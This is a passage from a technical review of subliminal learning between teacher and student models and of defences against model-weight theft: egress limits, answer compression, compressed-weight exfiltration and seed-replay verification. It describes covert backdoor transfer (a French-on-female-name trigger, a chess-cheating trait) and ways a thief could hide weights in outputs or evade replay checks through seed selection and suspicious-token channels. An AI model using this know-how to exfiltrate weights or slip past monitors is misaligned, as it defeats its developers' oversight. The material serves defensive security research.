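The student picks this up through ordinary training, without being given a code, and nobody designed one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler experiment that shows how this can happen. It uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs with no task. The researchers train the teacher on digits and ignore the extra outputs, which change anyway because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights, sees only images of random noise, and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs. It ends up recognising digits much better than chance, although it never sees a digit, a label or a logit for any digit.

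The standard explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let J be the matrix of how much each additional output changes with each weight. If d is small, the teacher's additional outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. The student's first training step reduces this difference by moving its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student's weights move either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it.

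This argument covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that gradient alignment in the digit experiment stayed weak but positive throughout training and helped cause the transfer. A countermeasure called liminal training weakened the alignment, but the student still learned to recognise digits.

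### Do teacher and student need the same starting point?

The calculation fails if teacher and student start from different weights, because each then has its own J. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must therefore share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models, using versions that differ in initial weights, training data order or both. Students learned from number sequences written by a teacher that preferred a certain animal. Tang and colleagues counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control student did. The control students' teacher had no such preference.

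| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the bottom row is far above chance, so a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. In another test, reported in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated larger models. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's outputs counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control.

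Researchers also disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, but Tang and colleagues observed it when they retrained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that pushes all its answers towards the trait.

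### Probabilities carry more than samples

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more complex than a favourite animal can pass from teacher to student. In one experiment, they trained the teacher to predict the output of a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher then wrote ordinary text, from which the researchers removed all digits and words related to the task. They then trained one student on the teacher's 32 highest probabilities at each position and another on only the sampled tokens.

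| Trait | Teacher | Student trained on top 32 probabilities | Student trained on sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (share of variance explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% at best |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | nearly always | 58.3% | not tested |
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | not tested | 59.8% |

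The student's 0.38 in the first task is a modest success, since a simple linear formula explains 0.27 of the variance. Before training, the chess model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games, and the letter-counting model gave the right answer 27.3% of the time. The French habit is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in this case a female name. The students learned it from number sequences that contained neither names nor French, and they never answered in French without the trigger. Training on probabilities worked with 90,000 sequences, while the student trained on sampled tokens needed a data set 50 times larger.

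A sampled token gives only noisy information about the teacher's probabilities, which partly explains the difference. But *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that with enough examples, this noise mostly averages out at the first training step, so that step points in nearly the same direction with either kind of data. The noise becomes a limit as training continues, though more independent examples delay this.

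Some of the signal in number sequences comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

### Filtering and paraphrasing the training data

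Such data contains little that a filter for suspicious content could flag. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) instead tried to estimate how much each token in the training data contributes to the trait. Their best method worked well in some cases, such as a preference for dogs in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, where the tokens it ranked in the top 10% had the same effect as the whole data set. It separated harmful from harmless tokens less clearly for a preference for elephants, and rankings of entire sequences of numbers were almost useless in most tests on an OLMo model.

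Ignoring "divergence tokens" during training worked better in most cases. These are the positions, about a tenth of the data, where teachers with different preferences would have picked different tokens. To find them, a defender must train several versions of the teacher with other preferences, which is hard without knowing what trait to look for.

Paraphrasing helps only if a trusted model does it. *Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Gisler and colleagues instead had the biased teacher itself paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, the biased teacher's students still showed a preference 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were two to three points,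 and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Even when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points.

A defender can also look for the trait rather than the tokens that carry it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction with roughly the same effect as training on the data. SALVE approximately recovered the instruction that had given the teacher its trait, even when the data had failed to influence a student or was mixed with unrelated data. All the main tests used data that researchers had created to study this effect, so the method's rate of false alarms on ordinary training data is still unknown.

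### Fewer values, coarser values or none

A service can limit all these channels by returning less data. The table gives upper limits on how much a sender could hide at one position, for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Identifying the token for each returned value takes up to 17 bits.

| What the service returns | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| All logits in BF16 | 2,048,000 |
| All logits in FP8 | 1,024,000 |
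| Top 20 tokens with BF16 values | 660 |
| Top 5 tokens with BF16 values | 165 |
| Top 5 tokens with values on a scale of 100 steps | 118 |
| One token | 17 |

Cutting the list of log-probabilities to five values lowers the limit on how much data it can carry by a factor of more than 12,000, while halving the precision of every value lowers it only by a factor of two. Truncation also protects prompts, because the inverter that Morris and colleagues built to recover them performed poorly until it received almost the entire list. However, a customer who can set logit bias can rebuild the missing values.

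Truncating a teacher's outputs to its highest probabilities does not stop subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on text the students had written themselves, with the teacher supplying only its top probabilities at each position. A preference for bears passed to the student at every list length the team could evaluate, most strongly when the lists kept 5 to 30 of the 50,304 values. Removing 43 animal names from the lists sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Truncation would be a small change for developers in this setting, because several distillation methods already keep only the top values to save storage.

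Honest users lose little when a service rounds log-probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes each probability by about 5% at most, so a true 50% appears as something between 47.6% and 52.6%. That is accurate enough for many checks of calibration, which compare a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. Rounding is unlikely to stop subliminal learning, though, because enough sampled tokens can transmit a backdoor even without any probabilities.

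Random noise distorts the logits more, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts a token's odds by about 10%. Carlini and colleagues found that adding noise to the logits makes the stolen last layer less accurate, but they did not measure how much the noise harms the service. The noise also has to be the same whenever a customer repeats a query, because independent noise averages out.

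Returning no log-probabilities has the greatest drawbacks. A customer would have to sample 2,500 answers, instead of reading one number, to estimate a probability near 50% to within about one percentage point. Evaluators measuring the probability a model assigns to a given text need the log-probability of every token in it, including tokens outside the top five. OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for prompt tokens, but the company removed that option in 2023. Student models would also learn more slowly from sampled tokens alone, whether the developer wants them to acquire a useful skill or avoid an unwanted trait.

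Withholding logits and log-probabilities does not fully protect prompts either. In 2023, Morris and colleagues considered returning only text and always picking the most likely token a foolproof defense. *PTP* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict text backwards, one token at a time, to reconstruct the prompt from the answer's text.

If providers restricted access to logits, outside auditors would lose a useful tool. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the pattern in a model's logits identifies it like a signature. In tests on a small Pythia model, the pattern distinguished one stage of training from the stages just before and after. If the logits change but the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably altered the hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the pattern changes too, the provider has updated the last layer or switched models. Customers could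 use this to detect unannounced changes, or to catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm of revealing a model's width, and advised providers to consider leaving the interface unchanged.

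## Weight theft as a question of bandwidth, 2024 to 2026

A company that sells a model's answers has to let data out of its servers, and an intruder there can smuggle out the weights in that traffic. The defences described so far reduce how much an intruder can hide in each number or token. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt, instead proposed an egress limit, which caps the total data that may leave a server or data centre in a given time. If only 10 gigabytes can leave in a day, a thief cannot take more than that, however well the data is hidden.

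The idea relies on the size of the weights. Emails or source code are small enough to send out under any limit that leaves a service usable, but the weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. Whether a limit protects them depends on how long the theft would take and whether the owner would notice in time.

### How much text a model sends out

An egress limit cannot be lower than the traffic customers need, so it protects the weights only if the model is large compared with its output. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to send out, over its whole life, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, an influential rule for spending a training budget well, developers train on about 20 tokens per weight. He reasoned that if a model processed vastly more tokens than that for customers, the company would have done better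 to spend more on training and sell a better model. Output is smaller still because most of the tokens a model processes are in prompts, which never need to leave the data centre. Discarded drafts and most intermediate reasoning can stay there too.

Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 TB that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 TB, or 16 times the size of the model. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, they would take up 10 TB. His colleague Fabien Roger achieved compression below one bit per token in an experiment with small models. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the model.

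The argument is weaker for cheap models, which developers keep small because they expect to run them a great deal. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that his proposal would rule out theft, except by a physical break-in, at fairly low cost, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence.

A limit on outgoing data is easier to enforce than most security measures because the device at the boundary only has to count the data leaving. Greenblatt described a data centre with a single entrance, where guards would search departing staff for storage devices. Splitters on the outgoing fibre-optic cable would feed several independent counters, and the cable could not carry data much faster than the service needs. The timing of messages could still carry extra bits, but he thought designers could keep the number negligible.

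### One terabyte a day

The time needed to steal a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the amount of data the thief can send per day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post by Roy Rinberg, assumes a 1 TB model and a company that produces 1 TB of text a day. If the egress limit equals that traffic and a thief uses all of it, the theft takes one day.

Rinberg based the figure for text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models that handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed two bytes per token, counted half of the tokens as output and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB in the post, so his assumptions give about 4 TB a day. A reader commenting on the post started from Google's totals and arrived at 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day,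 and gave the same range for the size of leading models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has three trillion weights, for example, which take up 1.5 TB at four bits each and 3 TB at eight.

Compression can help either the thief or the defender. A thief can shrink the weights to perhaps a sixteenth of their size before sending them, and a defender can shrink outgoing text to about a tenth of its size and lower the limit on outgoing data to match.

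| Model size | Text per day | No compression | Weights 16 times smaller | Text 10 times smaller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 10 days | 15 hours |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 9 minutes | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | 10 days | 15 hours | 100 days | 6 days |
| 10 TB | 10 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 10 days | 15 hours |

These are worst cases, in which the thief uses every permitted bit and customers receive nothing. A thief who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long.

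Limits on bandwidth do little to protect small secrets. Rinberg gives the example of a team that runs a public model with a private 100 MB low-rank adapter. If the team's normal traffic is 1 GB a day, an attacker could extract the adapter in 2.4 hours at that rate.

### Growing traffic, parallel theft and peaks

A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a thief who hides 128 bytes in every user session. Leaking a 0.64 TB model this way would take 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion. (The reader gave 550 and 5.5.) A cap on total output still applies when the theft is spread over many sessions, but a busier service needs a higher cap. Greenblatt replied that his proposal assumes the output is roughly the same size as the weights, which he still thought likely for a company's most capable model.

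Companies also run copies of a model on many machines. A thief who has broken into ten data centres can take a tenth of the weights from each, so how long the theft takes depends on their combined limits. Rinberg considers an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

Limits must also leave slack for traffic peaks. If a service sends 1 TB on an average day and its limit is 2 TB, a thief could use the spare capacity to copy a 1 TB model in a day without disrupting customers. Rinberg suggests token-bucket rate limiting, a standard method that permits short bursts but caps the total over a longer period, such as a day. (The tokens here are permissions to send data, not pieces of text.) This removes much of the slack, though the daily cap must still allow for unusually busy days.

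Another reader asked whether all requests to OpenAI could fail for 24 hours without anyone noticing. Rinberg agreed that a complete takeover was unlikely and said the times could be scaled accordingly. He thought a limit should turn a theft that finishes before people can respond into one that lasts days or weeks, which gives monitoring a chance to stop it.

Employees also create traffic, for instance when they download server logs or the results of large automated tests. Greenblatt proposed moving such work to a neighbouring data centre with its own egress limit. He was less convinced by a suggestion to let out only text to which a small, secret language model assigns high probability. Unlikely text already uses up the allowance faster, because it takes more bits when compressed.

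### Stealing a compressed copy

The limit also has to allow for a thief who takes a compressed copy of the weights. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, a workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, reported that thieves could compress a model by a factor of up to 16 with little loss. A longer study that followed, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), explains that thieves can compress a model further than ordinary users because they can accept a copy that needs rebuilding and retraining first, while a company that compresses a model to run it cheaply needs it to work straight away.

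Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared codebook, then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. They then rebuilt the model and trained it briefly to repair the damage. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU accuracy |
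|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The claim of 16-fold compression rests on the smaller model at 1.15 bits. It lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but on ordinary web text it gave the correct token about a third less probability on average. Repairing it took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights learned almost nothing from the same training, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

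The larger model fared worse, perhaps because it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that large models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama 3 70B could shrink by a factor of 160. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the resulting model still worked.

The saving also depends on the starting format. If a 1 TB model already uses four bits per weight, going down to one bit makes it only four times smaller, and the worst-case theft takes six hours instead of 1.5 hours.

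Brown and colleagues also estimated theft times for a more cautious thief, who hides the weights in answers to fake customer accounts. If M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the data sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of the data that can hide a message, the theft takes

T = Mc / (E × N × s) days.

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights (3.6 TB), 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. That share is slightly more than the entropy Roger and Greenblatt measured in chat answers. The table applies the formula to their four kinds of service, with and without 16-fold compression.

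| What an average user receives per day | Full weights | Weights 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 375 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

Images, speech and video matter more than compression because they force the service to raise its bandwidth limit. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers that send only text to the machines that produce speech or video.

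If the defender has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, the thief gets the full weights out through a text-only service 0.2% of the time and the compressed weights 69% of the time. The thief's real odds are probably worse, because the model leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on a hacked server and the added risk of detection from heavier traffic. The defender can also reduce the share s. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that replaying answers can slow this kind of theft about 200-fold.

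### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues tried to make a model harder to compress by training it so that its weights were less correlated, but this increased the size of the thief's file by only 3% to 10%. They also examined a proposal to keep transforming the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. (Greenblatt had suggested regularly shuffling the units for the same purpose.) An attacker could undo much of the transformation mathematically and make a single layer usable again with little training, but recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

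Their preferred measure is a watermark that records where and when a copy was made. It can help the owner identify a stolen model and find the leak, but it cannot stop a theft. Adding 128 bits to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived light fine-tuning without error. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

### Compressing the answers

Since it is hard to stop a thief from compressing the weights, a defender can gain more by compressing the legitimate traffic. Greenblatt described a system with an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which serves customers. Both also hold a weaker model whose theft would matter less. The inner centre uses the weaker model to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses it to restore the text.

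The method is arithmetic coding, used here to compress text rather than to hide data in it. The weaker model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and encoding the token actually chosen takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, one with 99% takes 0.015 bits, and one with 1/128 takes seven. The better the weaker model predicts the stronger model's output, the fewer bits have to cross the boundary.

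In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far text can be compressed. Their compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the size of the same tokens stored at 15 to 17 bits each. On real chatbot conversations, the open model Mistral 7B achieved a ratio of 0.18. They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained a low-rank adapter for each of ten topics. Using the adapter that matched a conversation's topic lowered the ratio to 0.09. Programming improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

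In practice the system has to guess the topic. A program that chose the adapter from the prompt alone picked the right one only 55% of the time. The ratio was still 0.10, because even a wrong adapter helped. For the 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily text, the worst-case theft time rises from one day to about 5.6 days with the plain model and 10 days with the adapters.

This kind of compression doesn't change the answer, so users lose no quality, but the operator must run the weaker model at both ends. Both copies must compute exactly the same probabilities, and rounding differences between chips can garble an answer. Streaming adds further overhead. To keep it small, Greenblatt suggested sending about ten tokens at a time for a batch of perhaps 128 customers.

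Rewriting saves more space but changes the text. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's large model, solve problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and then restate each solution as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer. The compression ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when they generated ten versions and kept the smallest. The rewritten solutions were about four times shorter but only half as large after compression, because stock phrases such as "Therefore" already compressed to almost nothing.

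At a ratio of 0.034, stealing the 1 TB model would take 29 days, but only if all traffic were mathematics. Picking the most compressible version changed accuracy by at most a few points. However, Rinberg and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were still clear or useful for learning, and a student who wants an explanation may need the sentences that rewriting removes.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

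The most extreme method sends only yes-or-no answers instead of text. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, drafts an answer in the outer data centre and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus answers them in the inner data centre, and Haiku revises its draft. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave, compared with about 18,000 bits for an ordinary Opus solution to an AIME problem.

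The table shows how many problems Haiku got right after this exchange, out of those that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions. This would not work in a real service, but it indicates what better questions might achieve.

| Test | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
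|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% | 13% |

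Rinberg and colleagues report recovering 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on the five easier tests and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. On four-option multiple-choice questions, two bits would be enough to send the answer itself.

Most of the improvement came from the procedure rather than from Opus's answers. The control did nearly as well in most tests and better in two, and in 31% of the successful cases every answer was "yes". Opus's answers helped most clearly in geometry. The test also favored the method, because Opus had the correct solution for reference, which a real service would not have.

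With the ten-bit channel, customers would therefore lose much of the larger model's capability, including 92% of the problems on Humanity's Last Exam that only the larger model could solve. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains, so the main obstacle is the quality of the questions. Haiku's questions sometimes checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong. In programming, they covered type hints and unusual inputs instead of the actual bug. Some knowledge also doesn't fit the format. For example, a model that cannot calculate the square root of 17 is unlikely to find its decimals by asking whether its approach is right.

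In the blog post, Rinberg says the method is not ready for production because it works for only some answers, and a failure may go unnoticed. Its usefulness for open-ended writing or advice is unknown. If it worked every time, it would extend the time needed to steal the 1 TB model to about 250 days. A service could fall back on ordinary compression whenever Opus detected that Haiku had failed, but the compressed text would soon make up most of the traffic. If half of all answers were sent as text at a compression ratio of 0.09, the theft would take about three weeks.

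### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its safety rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic considered these controls unusual and experimental, while many of the other main security measures in the document followed established practice. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In its announcement, the company said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

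As a side benefit, setting the limits forced Anthropic to find out how data were leaving its systems. The company also saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights, and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The ASL-3 protections it describes do not cover state attackers with novel methods or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic does not say what transfer rate the controls allow, so outsiders cannot work out how many days the controls would add to a theft.

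In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, reports that the company has built prototypes of isolated environments, mostly to measure how much they reduce productivity, and plans to run models in such environments soon. Anthropic has begun to check the content of traffic as well as its volume. A prototype running on live customer traffic tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now cryptographically signs all token traffic inside its systems. The signatures have so far revealed one rare, harmless fault.

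## Checking outputs by replaying them with the same seed, 2025

An egress limit caps how much data leaves a data centre, but a thief can still hide stolen weights in the permitted traffic. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed a way to check a model's answers for hidden data, in a paper they revised in March 2026. A trusted server recomputes answers the model has already sent, using the same prompt and seed, and looks for tokens that an uncompromised server would not have picked. The check doesn't change the answers, so it doesn't reduce their quality for customers.

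Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed the same test for another purpose in *DiFR* ("divergence from reference"). Four researchers worked on both papers. *DiFR* is meant to help customers verify that a company runs the model it advertises, at the promised precision and without bugs. Anthropic had recently disclosed one such bug, which kept its software from picking the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

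### One seed, one token

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, picks tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. For every token in the vocabulary, it derives a random number u between 0 and 1 from the seed and converts it into noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest sum. Here is one draw at temperature 1 for the three-token vocabulary from the first section.

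| Token | Logit | u | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

B wins this draw, although A has the highest logit. Over many draws, A wins 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%, as the softmax function requires. The token with the highest sum also has the smallest value of (−ln u)/exp(z), where z is its logit. Here −ln u behaves like the random time until an alarm clock rings, and dividing it by exp(z) makes the clock run exp(z) times as fast. If several such clocks run at once, each one's chance of ringing first is its share of the total speed, which is its softmax probability.

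A verifier with the logits and the seed knows that this draw can only produce B, so if an attacker sends A to encode a hidden bit, it won't match the seed's output.

Even perfectly secure steganography can't evade this check. It replaces the random draws with an encrypted message, so its output looks to the verifier like text sampled with the wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues compared answers from several honest setups and one with a wrong seed against a replay on a single H200 graphics chip. The table shows how many tokens matched.

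| Setup that wrote the answers | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 chip, like the verifier | almost 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Four H200 chips sharing the work | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| One A100 chip | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Four A100 chips sharing the work | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| One H200 chip with different software | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| One H200 chip with the wrong seed | 85% | 79% | 76% |

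Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at many positions only one token is likely. Even so, with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch of only 100 tokens with the wrong seed looked more suspicious than an honest batch in 99.99% of comparisons.

Methods that check only the model's internal activity would miss such a change. Karvonen and colleagues also developed a compact fingerprint of that activity. It reveals 4-bit quantization after two tokens, while the token test needs about 300. But a server can compute a correct fingerprint for any text, including text with a hidden message, so the fingerprint doesn't show how the server chose the tokens.

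### Why honest replays differ

The mismatches in the first five rows of the table are benign, meaning that only rounding caused them. The chip design, the software and the number of requests it handles at once all affect the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. In a model with many experts, a small rounding difference can also change which experts process a token, which may be why Qwen3-30B-A3B varies more than the other two models.

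Rounding usually changes the outcome only when two tokens nearly tie. In the example, B leads A by 0.69, far more than a typical rounding error. If A's noise had been 0.49, its sum would have been 2.49, and an error of 0.02 in one logit could have reversed the order. Karvonen and colleagues report that when the replayed token differs from the original, there are typically only two or three candidates.

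They put the share of matching tokens at over 98%, which fits most but not all of the setups in the table. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found benign mismatches at 0.40% to 1.75% of positions in four models. Outputs from commercial services may vary more. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B themselves.

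### Checking a finished text in one pass

If the verifier regenerated the answer from the beginning, one benign mismatch would make the rest of the comparison useless, because the text that follows "the cat sat on" differs from the text that follows "the cat sat beside".

The verifier therefore gives the model the whole conversation, including the finished answer. The logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, which are all known, so the model can compute every position in parallel. The verifier then repeats the random draw at each position and compares the result with the token the server sent. Each mismatch counts only once, because the model computes the next position from the server's token, not the verifier's.

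This parallel pass, called prefill, processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does, because a model generating text has to finish one token before it can start the next.

### What the attacker must not control

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker on the server can change every token it sends, while the outside accomplice controls the prompts. The defence works only under these conditions:

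- The verification server runs the correct code and does not itself leak the weights.
- A tamper-proof log records every prompt, answer and seed, and no answer leaves without a matching request.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the verifier checks.
- The attacker cannot choose or influence the seeds.
- No information leaves by other routes, such as the timing of answers.

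The paper contradicts itself on seeds. Its general threat model allows the accomplice to set them, while its detailed assumptions forbid any influence over them. The bounds hold only under the stricter assumption. An attacker who can try about a thousand seeds for each answer can usually find one whose honest output happens to encode all or nearly all of the next ten bits of the weights, and that output passes every replay.

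The two uses of replay therefore lead to conflicting advice about whether customers should set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to allow it so that customers can verify the answers, while Rinberg and colleagues advise against it. A company could draw the seed on a trusted machine and disclose it afterwards, but this would also let an accomplice work out which tokens the honest server should have picked.

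### From a score to a limit on leakage

Because honest replays differ, the verifier must decide which mismatches to accept. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest server with the same seed would have picked it, given the usual rounding noise. To estimate this, they assume that the noise in the logits follows a bell curve. For software that draws a single number u and adds up the token probabilities until they exceed it, they center a bell curve on u and measure how much of it falls within the range of values that would select the token.

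Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a simpler formula for Gumbel-max sampling. If a token's sum is Δ below the highest sum, and the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of s, the score is

ln Φ(−Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The prescribed token has Δ = 0 and a score of ln ½, or −0.69. The score falls as Δ grows.

The admissible set at a position contains every token whose score is at least a chosen threshold τ. A sender who stays within the set can convey at most the logarithm of its size. For a whole answer, with |Aₜ| for the size of the set at position t, the limit is

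Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits.

A position with only one admissible token can't carry any information. If a 500-token answer has two admissible tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else, it can carry at most ten bits. If every token could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000, the same answer could carry about 8,600 bits.

The number of admissible tokens depends heavily on how much noise the verifier assumes. With τ = −5 and s = 0.01, the formula accepts tokens up to 0.035 below the highest sum, so only B is admissible in the example. With s = 1, it accepts tokens up to 3.5 below, so all three are admissible and the position can carry 1.6 bits. Rinberg and colleagues tried values of s from 0.001 to 1 and many thresholds to find the combinations that leaked least for a given rate of false alarms.

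### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

The score is not perfectly calibrated. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens received the worst possible score, so alarms based on the score alone would often be false. Most of the sampled tokens were still among the 16 with the highest logits before noise. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added the token's rank by logit as another criterion, with a cutoff R set to 8 in their main comparison.

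| Class | Score | Rank by logit | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | τ or higher | any | log₂ of the size of the admissible set |
| Suspicious | below τ | within the cutoff | log₂ R, or 3 bits for R = 8 |
| Dangerous | below τ | beyond the cutoff | log₂ of the vocabulary, or about 17 bits |

Only honest tokens classed as dangerous count as false positives, which lowers the false-positive rate but creates a weakness. The paper adds up the bits in the last column over honest text, where suspicious tokens are rare, and its main comparison includes only settings that class fewer than 0.5% of tokens as suspicious. An attacker could send suspicious tokens much more often. If the operator ignored them, the attacker could choose among the top eight tokens at every position and send three bits per token, about 17% of the maximum.

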